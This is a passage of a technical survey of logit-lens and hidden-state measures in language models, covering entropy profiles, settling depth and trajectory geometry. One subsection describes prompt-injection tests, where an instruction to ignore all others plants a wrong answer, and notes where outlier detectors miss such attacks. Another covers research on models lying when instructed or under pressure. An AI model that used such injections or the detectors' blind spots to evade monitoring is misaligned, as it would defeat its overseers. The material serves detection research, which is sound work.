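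The last column uses Ali and colleagues' definition of the candidates, which is the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.6. They interpret a rise in entropy from one layer to the next as the model expanding this set, and a fall as the model pruning it. To support this, they measured the rank correlation between changes in entropy and changes in the number of candidates in four models. It was 0.74 for Llama-3.2-3B, 0.83 for Llama-3.2-1B, 0.85 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.88 for Gemma-2-2B. A value of 1 would mean that a larger rise in entropy always came with a larger rise in the number of candidates.

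Entropy and the candidate count both summarise the same distribution, so some correlation between them is inevitable. But the result rules out the possibility that entropy mostly reflects thousands of improbable tokens. A second check showed that neighbouring layers share many of their candidates. This supports the terms "expanding" and "pruning", which would be wrong if each layer replaced all the candidates with new ones.

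The choice of Shannon entropy also makes little difference. Rényi entropy,

H_α = log(Σ pᵢ^α) / (1 − α)

is a family of measures that approaches Shannon entropy as α approaches 1. Smaller values of α give more weight to improbable tokens. Profiles kept their structure for α between about 0.5 and 20. Outside that range, profiles of different texts became almost identical.

Ali and colleagues usually describe a longer answer by joining the profiles of successive tokens end to end, though they can also average them. With 32 layers and 32 generated tokens, joining gives 1,024 numbers. The result has a fixed length only if every answer has the same number of profiles, so for texts of up to 256 tokens, they cut each text into eight equal windows and computed one profile per window.

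### What the profiles distinguish

The first comparison covered 12 models from the GPT, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Ali and colleagues gave each model a blank prompt, let it generate text and averaged the entropy profiles over the generated tokens. In a two-dimensional plot, the models grouped by family more than by size. In GPT models, entropy started high and gradually fell as the predictions narrowed. In Llama models, it started low, rose to a long plateau and fell at the end. When the researchers stretched the profiles to a common length, small and large models of the same family had similar profiles.

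A classifier that gives each profile the majority label of its three nearest neighbours identified the model's family with an F1 score of 0.98, where F1 combines precision with the share of cases found and 1 is perfect. It identified the model's size class, out of four, with a score of 0.96. Because there were only 12 models and the data was split in half at random, profiles from the same model probably appeared in both training and test data. In that case, the classifier could score well just by recognising individual models, and the scores don't show that it would place a new model in the right family.

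The logit lens may also contribute to the differences between model families. Belrose and colleagues found that it works much better for some families than for others. A family's typical profile could therefore reflect how well the unembedding matrix fits its intermediate hidden states, as well as how its models choose tokens. Repeating the comparison with a tuned lens would help separate these effects.

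To compare tasks, the researchers combined short children's stories with instructions to continue the story, count its words, or name its main idea or subject. They wrote two versions of each instruction and produced 800 prompts for each task. The instruction came before the story in some prompts and after it in others. As a control, some prompts contained a story with its words shuffled. If the profiles depended only on whether the model was reading a coherent story, the classifier should have done poorly on these prompts.

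The nearest-neighbour classifier distinguished the three tasks with an average AUROC between 0.95 and 0.98 in six instruction-tuned models with 1 billion to 9 billion parameters. Scrambling the stories therefore did not destroy the signal. But the instructions stayed intact, and a text search for "how many words" or "number of words" could have identified the counting task. The result shows that different tasks produce different entropy profiles, but not whether the profiles contain any information that the text doesn't.

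The same applies to a test on output format, in which models wrote a poem, a scientific piece or a chat log on each of 150 topics. The AUROC was 0.99 for Gemma-2-2B and 0.98 for Llama-3.2-1B, but a person can also distinguish these formats by reading the text.

A comparison of layers gives better evidence that the intermediate readouts matter. Using the story tasks and Gemma-2-2B, Ali and colleagues gave the classifier only part of each profile:

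| Layers used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| First only | 0.68 |
| Middle only | 0.79 |
| Last only | 0.77 |
| First, middle and last | 0.86 |
| All | 0.90 |

The last layer's entropy can be computed from the output probabilities alone, so the rest of the profile added 0.13 or 0.14 in this test. The full profile scored below the 0.98 it reached for the same model in the main experiment, probably because the model here drew tokens at random from its distribution, whereas in the main experiment it always gave the same answer to a prompt.

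### Wrong answers and instructed lies

The profiles are much less informative about whether an answer is correct. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, the nearest-neighbour classifier separated a model's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.74, depending on the model and the wording of the prompt. Ali and colleagues compared these scores only with random guessing, so it is unclear whether the whole profile detects errors better than the entropy of the final output.

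In earlier work, Dombrowski and Corlouer (2024) compared truthful answers with deliberate falsehoods, which they describe in *An Information-Theoretic Study of Lying in LLMs* and a post with the same title. They started from the finding that lying takes people more mental effort than telling the truth. A language model performs the same number of operations in every forward pass, so they looked for a difference in the layer readouts instead. They told zephyr-7b-beta either to complete a statement truthfully or to lie, and kept only the statements for which it could do both. Just before the answer, the readouts in the middle and later layers had higher entropy when the model was lying, and they approached the final distribution later. Two Llama models gave similar results, and so did the tuned lens, which makes it less likely that the effect came from the logit lens's bias.

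The researchers acknowledge that the higher entropy could arise simply because a model asked for a falsehood has more suitable tokens to choose from. "The capital of France is", for example, has one true completion and many false ones. A truthful answer to an open question might show similarly high entropy. The effect was also much weaker on a dataset of statements that the model often failed to complete correctly even when told to be truthful. The study was exploratory and used no formal statistical tests.

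*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) reports a closely related analysis, applying the logit lens to a Llama model. In one example, the prompt asked for a lie about the capital of Australia. At one of the last tokens of the prompt, the readout in the late layers favoured the truth, "Canberra", with an entropy of about 2. Two tokens later, the readout was spread over "New York", "Sydney" and "Perth", with an entropy of about 6. This looks like rehearsal of the lie before the model writes anything, but the same kind of rehearsal appeared when the model was answering truthfully, so it can't serve as a sign of lying.

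Both studies use lies that the model was instructed to tell. Lies that a model tells without such an instruction are hard to label. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes a dataset that treats an answer as a candidate lie if the model gave it under pressure and it contradicts the model's answer to a neutral question. A second, stricter check changed about 25% of the labels.

### Skipping the layers where entropy changes most

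Ali and colleagues also intervened in the computation that the profile describes, using MMLU questions and six Llama and Gemma models. For each question, they found the layers where entropy rose most and those where it fell most. They then reran the model with one group's additions to the residual stream set to zero. They removed between 10% and 50% of the layers this way and compared the loss of accuracy with the effect of removing random layers.

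In the Llama models, removing only the layer with the largest rise in entropy reduced accuracy to chance. In three of the four Gemma models, removing layers where entropy rose also did more damage than removing layers where it fell. The exception was the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, where removing the layers with falling entropy did more damage. The base version followed the general pattern and has the same architecture, so the difference must come from training, though Ali and colleagues do not identify which part is responsible.

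The experiment shows that the layers with large rises in entropy are necessary for good answers in most of these models, but not that the rise itself is necessary. Setting a layer's addition to zero removes everything the layer does, including any facts it retrieves and any information it moves between tokens. The rise in entropy could be a side effect of something else the layer does.

Depth is another possible explanation. Llama profiles start low and rise to a plateau, so the largest rise may tend to occur at an early layer, which all later layers depend on. Random removal doesn't control for this, because it picks layers from the whole network. A stricter test would remove the same layer for different questions and check whether the damage was greater on questions where that layer had raised the entropy.

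Pettyjohn and colleagues give a separate reason for caution. They used lens readouts to find where toxic words were most prominent in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, then subtracted a "toxicity direction" at each kind of component. Components with more visible toxicity tended to be worse places to intervene (rank correlation −0.43). The outputs of feedforward blocks had the least visible toxicity, but subtracting the direction there reduced toxic text the most.

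### Detecting prompt injection

A prompt injection is text that an attacker places in a model's input to override its instructions. Belrose and colleagues tested whether such attacks can be detected from the layer readouts. They gave Pythia 12B nine multiple-choice tasks, with and without an instruction to ignore all others and print a particular wrong answer. They kept only the log-probabilities of the possible answers from each layer's readout and joined them into one vector. A question with four answers and a model with 32 layers would give a vector of 128 numbers.

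They then trained two standard outlier detectors on vectors from normal prompts only. One of them, the local outlier factor, checks whether a new point lies in a sparser region than its nearest neighbours. The table shows its AUROC alongside that of a baseline that applies a variant of the Mahalanobis distance to the middle layer's hidden state instead of the readouts.

| Task | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Middle hidden state |
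|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| MNLI | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| QNLI | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| QQP | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| SST-2 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| MC-TACO | 0.68 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| SciQ | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The tuned lens and the single-layer baseline, which used no lens, were both perfect on the first five tasks, which ask the model to classify a text or a pair of texts. The tuned lens clearly beat the baseline only on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions. Its lead over the logit lens also depended on the detector. With the other detector, an isolation forest, the gap between the two lenses on the five classification tasks ranged from 0.03 to 0.22.

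Pettyjohn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with GPT-2, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, and added a tenth task. They used up to 1,000 examples per task for the two smaller models and 200 for the largest. These are their average AUROCs with the local outlier factor:

| Model and tasks | Logit lens | Low-rank tuned lens | Full tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, five classification tasks | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.992 |
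| Llama 3 8B, five classification tasks | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, five classification tasks | 0.999 | 0.997 | not trained |
| GPT-2, all ten tasks | 0.844 | 0.834 | 0.846 |
| Llama 3 8B, all ten tasks | 0.920 | 0.893 | 0.898 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, all ten tasks | 0.862 | 0.889 | not trained |

Detection on the five classification tasks was again almost perfect, but this time the logit lens did as well as the trained lenses. Pettyjohn and colleagues conclude that the large gap in the 2023 results appears to be specific to the Pythia models. The trained lens did better on some knowledge questions in the 70B model, with 0.80 against 0.68 on ARC-Easy and 0.67 against 0.56 on SciQ.

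Attacks on questions that test knowledge remained hard to detect with every lens. Weak attacks may be part of the reason, since detection in 2023 was best where the attack succeeded most fully. They are probably not the whole reason, because detection on these questions was still poor in the 70B model, where the attack produced the planted answer in every example of the median task. The format of the answers may matter too. A classification task offers the same few answers every time, so normal prompts can produce similar vectors. Each science question has its own answers, so normal vectors vary more and an attack stands out less.

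Neither experiment used more than one attack sentence. An unexpected but harmless sentence in the same position might also trigger the detector. The results therefore support using readouts to detect prompts that differ from the usual ones for a fixed task. They are weaker evidence that the readouts identify malicious intent, or that the method would work for a chatbot with no usual prompt.

### How much the context helps at each layer

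An entropy profile describes one run of the model. A second run without part of the input can show what that part contributed. Kim, Lamb and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting LLM Hallucination Through Layer-wise Information Deficiency*, use this idea to find questions that a given passage doesn't answer. With the logit lens, they calculate how well each layer predicts the words of the question, with the passage and without it. For a question q of T tokens and a context c,

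Hₗ(q | c) = −(1/T) Σₜ log₂ pₗ(qₜ | q₁ … qₜ₋₁, c)

Iₗ = Hₗ(q | no context) − Hₗ(q | c)

LI = Σₗ Iₗ

where pₗ is the readout at layer l. The sum, LI, is the layer-wise usable information. Kim and colleagues call H an entropy, but it measures the average surprise at the actual words of the question and not the spread of the distribution. A readout that is confident and wrong has a low Shannon entropy and a high surprise.

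Suppose the surprise at three layers is 12, 9 and 6 bits per token without the passage, and 14, 8 and 4 with it. The passage makes prediction worse by 2 bits at the first layer, and better by 1 bit at the second and 2 bits at the third. LI is therefore 1, while the last layer alone would give 2.

The method needs no labels and little extra computation. The second run processes only the question, which is usually much shorter than the passage, so the total computation was 1.01 to 1.16 times that of one forward pass on three datasets. Kim and colleagues estimate that semantic entropy, which compares the meanings of many sampled answers, takes about 100 times as much computation as one pass. They report that LI separated answerable from unanswerable questions better than semantic entropy and several other measures on all three datasets.

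However, the score is sensitive to the wording of the prompt. In one example, a story about a fish named Asta answers the question "What was the name of the fish?" but not "Were they excited?". The two questions scored −6.8 and −7.7 without an added instruction, and 0.2 and −0.4 with the instruction "Is this answerable?". Adding the instruction raised the scores by about 7, while the answerable and unanswerable questions differed by less than 1 with either prompt. Across 100 examples from one dataset, answerable and unanswerable questions scored almost the same with that instruction (0.322 and 0.321), but 0.161 and −0.023 with the prompt "Do you like your answer?". A threshold chosen for one prompt would therefore not work for another.

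Kim and colleagues also argue that summing over all layers works better than using any single layer. On questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, LI classified 75% correctly, compared with 52% for a method that used the last layer and 26% for one that used the first. If the two classes were balanced, as in their main experiments, guessing would get about 50%, so the first layer's 26% is weak evidence for the sum. On a second dataset, LI classified 56% correctly and the last-layer method 55%. The evidence for using all the layers is therefore weaker here than in Ali and colleagues' comparison, where the classifier could weigh each layer's entropy separately and rises didn't cancel falls.

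### Sets of answers with a chosen error rate

Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, apply the same measure to answers. The question takes the place of the passage, and LI measures how much it helps each layer to predict the words of a sampled answer. They use LI in conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of answers and controls how often the set contains no correct one. The procedure has four steps:

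1. The model answers each question many times, for example 20 times, and the researchers group answers that are the same.
2. They rescale LI to lie between 0 and 1 within each question and average it over each group. An answer's reliability is the mean of this value and the share of samples that gave the answer.
3. On calibration questions with known answers, they record 1 minus the reliability of the best correct answer. To allow an error rate of 10% with 99 calibration questions, they take the 90th smallest value as the threshold.
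4. For a new question, they return every answer for which 1 minus the reliability is at or below the threshold.

For example, if 12 of 20 samples give answer B with an average rescaled LI of 0.8, its reliability is (0.8 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.7. If the other 8 give answer C with an average of 0.3, its reliability is (0.3 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.35. A threshold of 0.5 returns only B, because 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 is below the threshold and 1 − 0.35 = 0.65 is above it. A threshold of 0.7 returns both.

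The guarantee on the error rate holds for any score, not just LI, as long as the calibration questions and the new questions come from the same source. Even a random score keeps the guarantee, and a better score only makes the sets smaller. But if none of the model's sampled answers are correct for 15% of the questions, no threshold can bring the error rate down to 10%.

When the calibration questions come from a different subject from the test questions, the guarantee no longer applies, and the quality of the score matters more. Wang and colleagues calibrated five models on one subject and tested them on another. Compared with SConU-Pro, an existing method based on outputs, their score reduced the share of sets without a correct answer from 14.4% to 11.9%, and the average set size from 2.17 answers to 1.80. Both measures improved in all five models. The gains were much smaller within a single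 medical dataset, where the error rate for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 23.2% to 22.6% and the set size from 1.70 to 1.63.

Half of the reliability score is the frequency of the answer, which can be computed without access to the model's internals. The comparison with SConU-Pro therefore tests frequency and LI together, and the layer readouts alone could contribute less.

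## When the answer is settled, and how much competition it met

To compare thousands of predictions, researchers often reduce an entropy profile, or another curve over the layers, to a single number. This number can describe how early the layer readouts reached the final answer, or how strongly they favoured a different answer before that.

### Reducing a curve to one number

Suppose a model has to complete "The capital of Illinois is". The right answer is Springfield, but Chicago is tempting because it is better known. At layer l, the log-odds of the right answer over the tempting one are

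Δₗ = ln pₗ(right) − ln pₗ(tempting)

where pₗ is the readout at that layer. Take an invented model with five layers and log-odds of −0.5, −2.0, −0.4, 0.8 and 1.5. At the second layer, Chicago is 7.4 times as probable as Springfield. At the last layer, Springfield is 4.5 times as probable as Chicago.

Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, reduce curves like this one in several ways:

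| Measure | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Area above zero | Sum of the positive Δₗ | 2.3 |
| Area below zero | Sum of the negative Δₗ, without the minus sign | 2.9 |
| Layer of fastest change | The l for which Δₗ₊₁ − Δₗ is largest | 2 |
| Change of mind | max(0, −minₗ Δₗ) | 2.0 |
| Time to decision | min { l : Δₖ has the same sign as Δ_L for every k ≥ l } | 4 |

Here L is the number of layers, and "time" is counted in layers. Change of mind measures the readouts' maximum preference for the tempting answer across layers. Time to decision is the first layer from which the preference no longer switches.

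The measures can disagree. In the example, the fastest change happens between layers 2 and 3, while Chicago is still ahead. If the first three values were all −2.0, the change of mind and the time to decision would stay the same, but the area below zero would rise from 2.9 to 6.0.

The area and the layer of fastest change also work for other curves, such as an entropy profile or the log-probability of the right answer. A further measure, called boosting, looks at what each layer adds to the scores of the two answers. If a layer adds s to the score of the right answer and t to the score of the tempting one, its boost is

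((s − t) + (|s| − |t|)) / √2

Boost separates promoting the right answer from suppressing the wrong one. A layer that adds 3 to "Springfield" and 1 to "Chicago" has a boost of 2.8. A layer that leaves "Springfield" unchanged and subtracts 2 from "Chicago" also widens the gap between them by 2, but its boost is 0.

### Prediction depth

Time to decision resembles an older measure, prediction depth, which Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) introduced in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*. They worked with image classifiers. At each layer, they found the 30 training images whose hidden states were closest to that of a new image and took the most common label among them. If cₗ is that label at layer l and c is the network's final label, then

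prediction depth = min { l : cₖ = c for every k ≥ l }

with the input counted as layer 0. If the labels from layer 0 onwards are cat, dog, dog, cat, dog, dog, and the final label is dog, the prediction depth is 4. The label "dog" first appeared at layer 1, but it did not last.

Prediction depths were low for clear, typical images and high for confusing or mislabelled ones. On images the networks had not seen in training, predictions with lower depths were more often correct. Prediction depths also agreed well between networks trained from different random starting points, and between similar network designs, so the measure doesn't just reflect one training run.

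However, prediction depth is more directly related to whether networks agree on an answer than to whether the answer is correct. Baldock and colleagues trained 250 networks on different random subsets of the same data. Almost all the networks gave the same label to an image with a low average depth, even when that label was wrong. An early answer can therefore be a confident mistake, a weakness that prediction depth shares with entropy.

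### Competition in models and in people

Hu and colleagues tested whether a model's layers behave like successive moments in a human decision. They studied two vision models and 18 language models, ranging from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to Llama 3.1 with 405 billion. The tasks covered six domains: recalling capitals, choosing between two capitals, sorting animals into categories, gender stereotypes about professions, judging whether arguments are valid, and recognising distorted images.

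Some items in the text domains had a tempting wrong answer, such as a whale, which looks like a fish but is a mammal. Others did not, such as a salmon, which is a typical fish. Some of the arguments were valid but had a conclusion that was hard to believe, or were invalid but had a believable conclusion.

Hu and colleagues found that the readouts tended to favour the wrong answer first in cases where people would be expected to feel a conflict. Mid-sized models were the most likely to show this two-stage pattern. This may be because small models often fail to reach the right answer at all and large ones reach it with less competition, but the study does not establish the cause.

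The second experiment compared the layer measures with human behaviour. For the capitals, 56 people typed their answers to 42 questions while the researchers logged every keystroke, using response times and deletions as signs of effort. Another 41 people chose between two answers by pressing a key. For the animals, the researchers used existing mouse-tracking data from 108 people, including how far each person's cursor bent from a straight path to the chosen category. They also used existing data for the arguments and images. The gender domain had no human data.

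Some of the layer measures might predict people's behaviour only because they correlate with the model's final output. Hu and colleagues therefore fitted two regressions for each comparison. The first used four properties of the last layer and all their interactions. These properties were the entropy, the rank and log-probability of the right answer, and its log-odds over the tempting one. The second regression added one layer measure. They compared the two with a Bayes factor, a ratio measuring how much better one regression accounts for the data than the other.

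Adding a layer measure improved the regression in many cases, including when the baseline used a middle layer instead of the last. In the text domains, measures of confidence in the right answer tended to explain more of the variation in people's accuracy, while measures of uncertainty tended to explain more of the variation in effort. For images, uncertainty explained accuracy better than it explained response time. For many other combinations of model, measure and behaviour, the measure explained almost none of the variation.

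The strength of this evidence is hard to judge, because in most domains the regressions allowed for differences between people but not between items. A layer measure has one value per question, however many people answer it. The typing experiment could yield up to 2,352 answers, but each measure had only 42 distinct values. If people answered a few questions slowly for some unrelated reason, a measure that happened to be high for those questions would look useful. Only the regressions for the arguments gave each item its own baseline.

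### Larger models and later layers

Larger models tended to explain more of the variation in human behaviour for the choice between capitals and for the arguments, but less for the animals. For recalling capitals, the benefit of size levelled off.

Part of the problem may be which layer researchers look at. Previous studies found that the word probabilities of larger models fit human reading times worse. Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, attribute this to using only the last layer. Word probabilities read from internal layers of larger models fit the human data as well as, or better than, those of smaller models. Earlier layers matched fast measures, such as how long the eyes rest on a word, and later layers matched slower ones, such as the N400, a brain response to words that don't fit their context.

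*Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path as the human brain* (2025) compared 17 language models with the brain activity of people listening to an audiobook and found a similar order. The first layers aligned best with early brain responses, and deeper layers with later ones.

Layers can align in order with human processing without each layer corresponding to a fixed amount of human time. Models that make nearly the same prediction can also reach it in very different ways. *Surprisal is Not a Theory* (Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues, 2026) applied the logit lens to sentences that people had also completed. The final probabilities of GPT-2 and Pythia-160M had a correlation of 0.92, but the probability of the likely endings rose gradually over Pythia's layers and changed sharply at GPT-2's last layer. The time to decision for the same sentence could therefore be early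 in one model and late in the other. Some of this difference may come from how well the lens fits the intermediate hidden states.

### Extrapolating from one word to the next

Barenholtz (2026), in *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs*, also relates hidden states to human effort, but follows them from word to word at a single layer. The measure, trajectory extrapolation error, takes the hidden states of the last few words, fits a straight line through them and extends it by one step. The error is the distance from that point to the actual hidden state of the new word. With three words, the fit simplifies to

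ĥₜ = (4hₜ₋₁ + hₜ₋₂ − 2hₜ₋₃) / 3

error = ‖hₜ − ĥₜ‖

If three hidden states are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0), extending the line through them gives (3, 0). A new word at (3, 0) has an error of 0, and one at (3, 4) has an error of 4.

The usual predictor of reading effort is surprisal, the negative log-probability of a word given the words before it. In a collection of stories with about 10,000 words, GPT-2's surprisal and extrapolation error had a correlation of only 0.044, so they measure different things. Barenholtz compared both with 845,479 reading times from 181 people. Words in the top third for surprisal and the bottom third for error took about 4% longer to read than words in the bottom third for both, or 12 milliseconds longer for a word that normally takes 300. Words with high error and low surprisal took about 0.8% longer, or 2.4 milliseconds for the same word.

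The effect of extrapolation error remained after controls for word length, frequency and surprisal, and it also appeared with two Pythia models. On garden-path sentences such as "The horse raced past the barn fell", which lead readers into a wrong interpretation, extrapolation error improved the predictions even though surprisal did not. But this test had only 24 sets of sentences, and the effect weakened when the regression gave each set its own baseline. The effect also depended on settings such as window length. At layer 6 of GPT-2, windows of three and seven words improved the fit, but a window of five did not.

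It is also doubtful that the hidden states at layer 6 follow a line. The absolute cosine between the fitted direction and the step to the current word was 0.44, which Barenholtz compares with 0.029 for random directions. But the fitted line and the current step share the previous word's hidden state. If the hidden states were scattered independently around an average, the cosine would be about 0.50 with a three-word window and 0.45 with a five-word window, compared with the measured 0.44 and 0.39. One word later, where the line and the step share no hidden state, the cosine fell to 0.10. Extrapolation error may still predict reading times, but these figures don't show that it measures a departure from an established direction.

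### Predictions that last, and predictions that lose confidence

Settling measures can also help detect errors. *Reliable Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies models that start with a row of blanks instead of writing from left to right. A masked diffusion model predicts all the blanks in one forward pass, keeps some of the predictions and repeats, so it needs a way to decide which predictions are safe to keep.

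The researchers apply the logit lens to the second half of the layers and compute two numbers for each blank. Persistence, K, is the number of consecutive layers, counting back from the last, whose top prediction is the token the model finally predicts. It is prediction depth counted from the last layer instead of the first. Confidence drop, r, is that token's highest probability across those layers minus its probability at the last layer. For example, if the top tokens in the last five layers are 7, 3, 3, 3 and 3, and the probabilities of "3" are 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, then K is 4 and r is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2.

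They tested the measures on 2,000 arithmetic problems with some of the digits hidden. The table shows error rates for the model Dream, for predictions with a final probability between 0.6 and 0.9:

| Persistence | Error rate, smallest drop | Error rate, largest drop |
|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 14.2% | 46.4% |
| 5 to 8 layers | 4.6% | 23.7% |
| 9 layers or more | 1.8% | 6.9% |

Predictions that lasted were wrong less often, and a loss of confidence near the end was a sign of error however long the prediction had lasted. All these predictions had final probabilities between 0.6 and 0.9, so the layers seem to add information that the output lacks. But that range is wide, and the lasting predictions may have had probabilities nearer the top.

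The practical gain was mostly speed. A decoder built by He and colleagues uses persistence and confidence drop within fixed blocks of text. It was faster than Fast-dLLM, which relies on final confidence, in all eight combinations of model and benchmark, but less accurate in seven. Accuracy improved when they added a separate rule that delays a prediction while earlier blanks are still uncertain.

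### When late settling goes with correct answers

A study of reasoning models found what looks like the opposite. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, measure how far each layer readout pₗ is from the final distribution p with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

Dₗ = H((p + pₗ) / 2) − H(p) / 2 − H(pₗ) / 2

which is 0 when the two are identical. A token settles at the first layer where Dₗ is at most 0.5. The deep-thinking ratio is the share of tokens in an answer that settle in roughly the last 15% of the layers. In a model with 36 layers, that means layer 31 or later.

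This definition is looser than prediction depth, because the readout only has to come close to the final distribution once. A token whose readout comes close at layer 10, moves away and returns at layer 34 counts as settled at layer 10. A readout split evenly between the final token and one other token also counts as settled, even if the final distribution puts almost all its probability on the final token.

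Chen and colleagues sampled 25 answers to each question in four sets of difficult mathematics and science problems, using eight model settings. They sorted the answers into five groups by deep-thinking ratio and correlated the ratio with accuracy across the groups. The average correlation was 0.687, compared with 0.605 for the best measure of output confidence. Each correlation was computed from five group averages, which hide most of the variation between individual answers, so the ratio would be a much weaker guide to any single answer.

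The result doesn't contradict the findings on persistence, since it concerns whole answers rather than single tokens. Long, rambling answers contain many routine words that settle early and lower the ratio. In one example, a wrong answer of 27,724 tokens had a ratio of 13.9%, while a correct answer of 3,725 tokens to the same question had a ratio of 19.0%. Brevity alone was nearly as good a sign of accuracy. Shorter answers were more accurate in 29 of the 32 combinations of model setting and benchmark, and answers with a higher ratio were more accurate in 30, but brevity had a lower average correlation with accuracy, at 0.594.

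The correlation also depends on the choice of distance. On one set of problems, it was 0.869 with the Jensen–Shannon divergence and −0.698 with the KL divergence.

### What difficulty means at a fixed depth

A standard language model sends every token through the same layers, however hard the input is. A late time to decision therefore means that the readouts matched the output only at a later layer, not that the model did more work. The question is whether the later layers do something different when the input is harder.

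In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) used the tuned lens to read out predictions at each layer of four models. Function words such as "the" became the top prediction at earlier layers than nouns and verbs did, and the first token of a multi-token fact appeared at a later layer than the rest. On multiple-choice questions, the permitted answers rose to the top of the readouts in the first half of the network, and the model selected one of them in the second half.

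They checked this last result without a lens. They took a hidden state from a sentiment question, whose answers are "positive" and "negative", and inserted it at the same layer while the model answered a question with options A to D. The model still chose a letter when they inserted the state at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they inserted it at a late one.

A prediction can also appear to settle early by coincidence. In Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top predictions at the first layer were among the ten most common tokens, and later layers overturned almost 80% of those guesses. When the right token is "the", a default guess looks like an early decision. On the sentiment task, the readouts on average favoured "positive" until the last layer, so the measured time to decision would tend to be early for positive reviews and late for negative ones, even if both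 were equally easy.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, reached a different conclusion by intervening in the computation. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much this changed the model's processing of later tokens. They then calculated a depth score,

d = Σₗ l · eₗ / Σₗ eₗ

where eₗ is the effect of skipping layer l. If three layers have effects of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the score is 1.7. A higher score means that later layers matter more. The score did not rise with the difficulty of mathematics problems, or with the number of facts that a question required the model to combine. There were only 20 examples at each level, so the test could have missed a small increase.

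The two studies measure different things. A readout can keep changing in the late layers because they adjust the probabilities of the next token, even if they compute no intermediate result that the model uses later. Csordás and colleagues found that layers in the second half had little effect on later tokens but still mattered for the current one. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) is consistent with this view, reporting that the depth-dependent part of a model's prediction error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers, as if many layers made similar small improvements. But this limited use of depth may come from training and not only from the architecture, since small transformers that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on mathematics used more depth for later steps.

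A model can use more computation on a hard problem by writing more tokens, because each token requires another forward pass. Chen and colleagues compared GPT-OSS-120B at low, medium and high reasoning settings. At higher settings, the model wrote longer answers and solved more problems, but its deep-thinking ratio fell.

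## How hidden states move through the layers

A hidden state can change greatly from one layer to the next while the layer readout stays the same, for instance when a layer stores information that a later token will need. Several groups therefore measure the hidden states directly, treating each state as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and successive states as points along a path.

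### Distance, turning angle and curvature

The displacement at layer l is the difference between the hidden states after and before it:

dₗ = hₗ − hₗ₋₁ = Aₗ + Fₗ

It is exactly what the layer's attention heads and feedforward block added to the residual stream. The path length is the sum of the lengths of all the displacements. The net displacement is the straight-line distance from the first state to the last. The turning angle is the angle between one displacement and the next:

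θₗ = arccos( dₗ · dₗ₊₁ / (‖dₗ‖ ‖dₗ₊₁‖) )

Suppose a model with two layers and two-entry hidden states takes a token from (1, 0) to (4, 0) and then to (4, 4).

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Displacements | (4, 0) − (1, 0) and (4, 4) − (4, 0) | (3, 0) and (0, 4) |
| Path length | 3 + 4 | 7 |
| Net displacement | Length of (3, 4) | 5 |
| Turning angle | Between (3, 0) and (0, 4) | 90°, or 1.57 radians |
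| Angles between successive states | (1, 0) and (4, 0); (4, 0) and (4, 4) | 0° and 45° |

The last row compares positions as seen from the origin, so it can differ greatly from the turning angle.

Researchers attach the word "curvature" to several quantities. Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, use it for the average turning angle. Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, use it in one definition for the cosine of that angle, which is 1 on a straight path and 0 at a right-angled turn. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalars*, take a formula from geometry:

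κ = √(‖v‖²‖a‖² − (v · a)²) / ‖v‖³

where v is a displacement and a is the next displacement minus v. In the example, v is (3, 0) and a is (−3, 4), which gives 12 / 27, or 0.44. For two steps of equal length s, the formula simplifies to sin θ / s. Two consequences matter later. Halving every step doubles the curvature even if the path has the same shape, and a complete reversal has a curvature of 0, the same as a straight line.

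A path through the hidden states can run across layers or across tokens. A path across layers follows one token, or an average of several, from the embedding to the output, and always has the same number of points. A path across tokens stays at one layer and follows the text, so it gets longer with every word. Barenholtz's extrapolation error, which predicted reading times, measured movement across tokens. Papers use "trajectory", "displacement" and "curvature" for both kinds of path, but the measurements have different explanations. For example, a large step from one token to the next may only mean that the next word is very different from the current one.

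### Chain-of-Embedding

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation*, designed an early detector that uses only the path across layers. Its input is the average hidden state of the answer's tokens at each layer. For each step from one layer to the next, it computes the distance Mₗ between the two states and the angle Aₗ between them as seen from the origin. It then divides each by the corresponding value for the first and last states, M₀ and A₀, and averages the difference:

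CoE-R = (1/L) Σₗ (Mₗ / M₀ − Aₗ / A₀)

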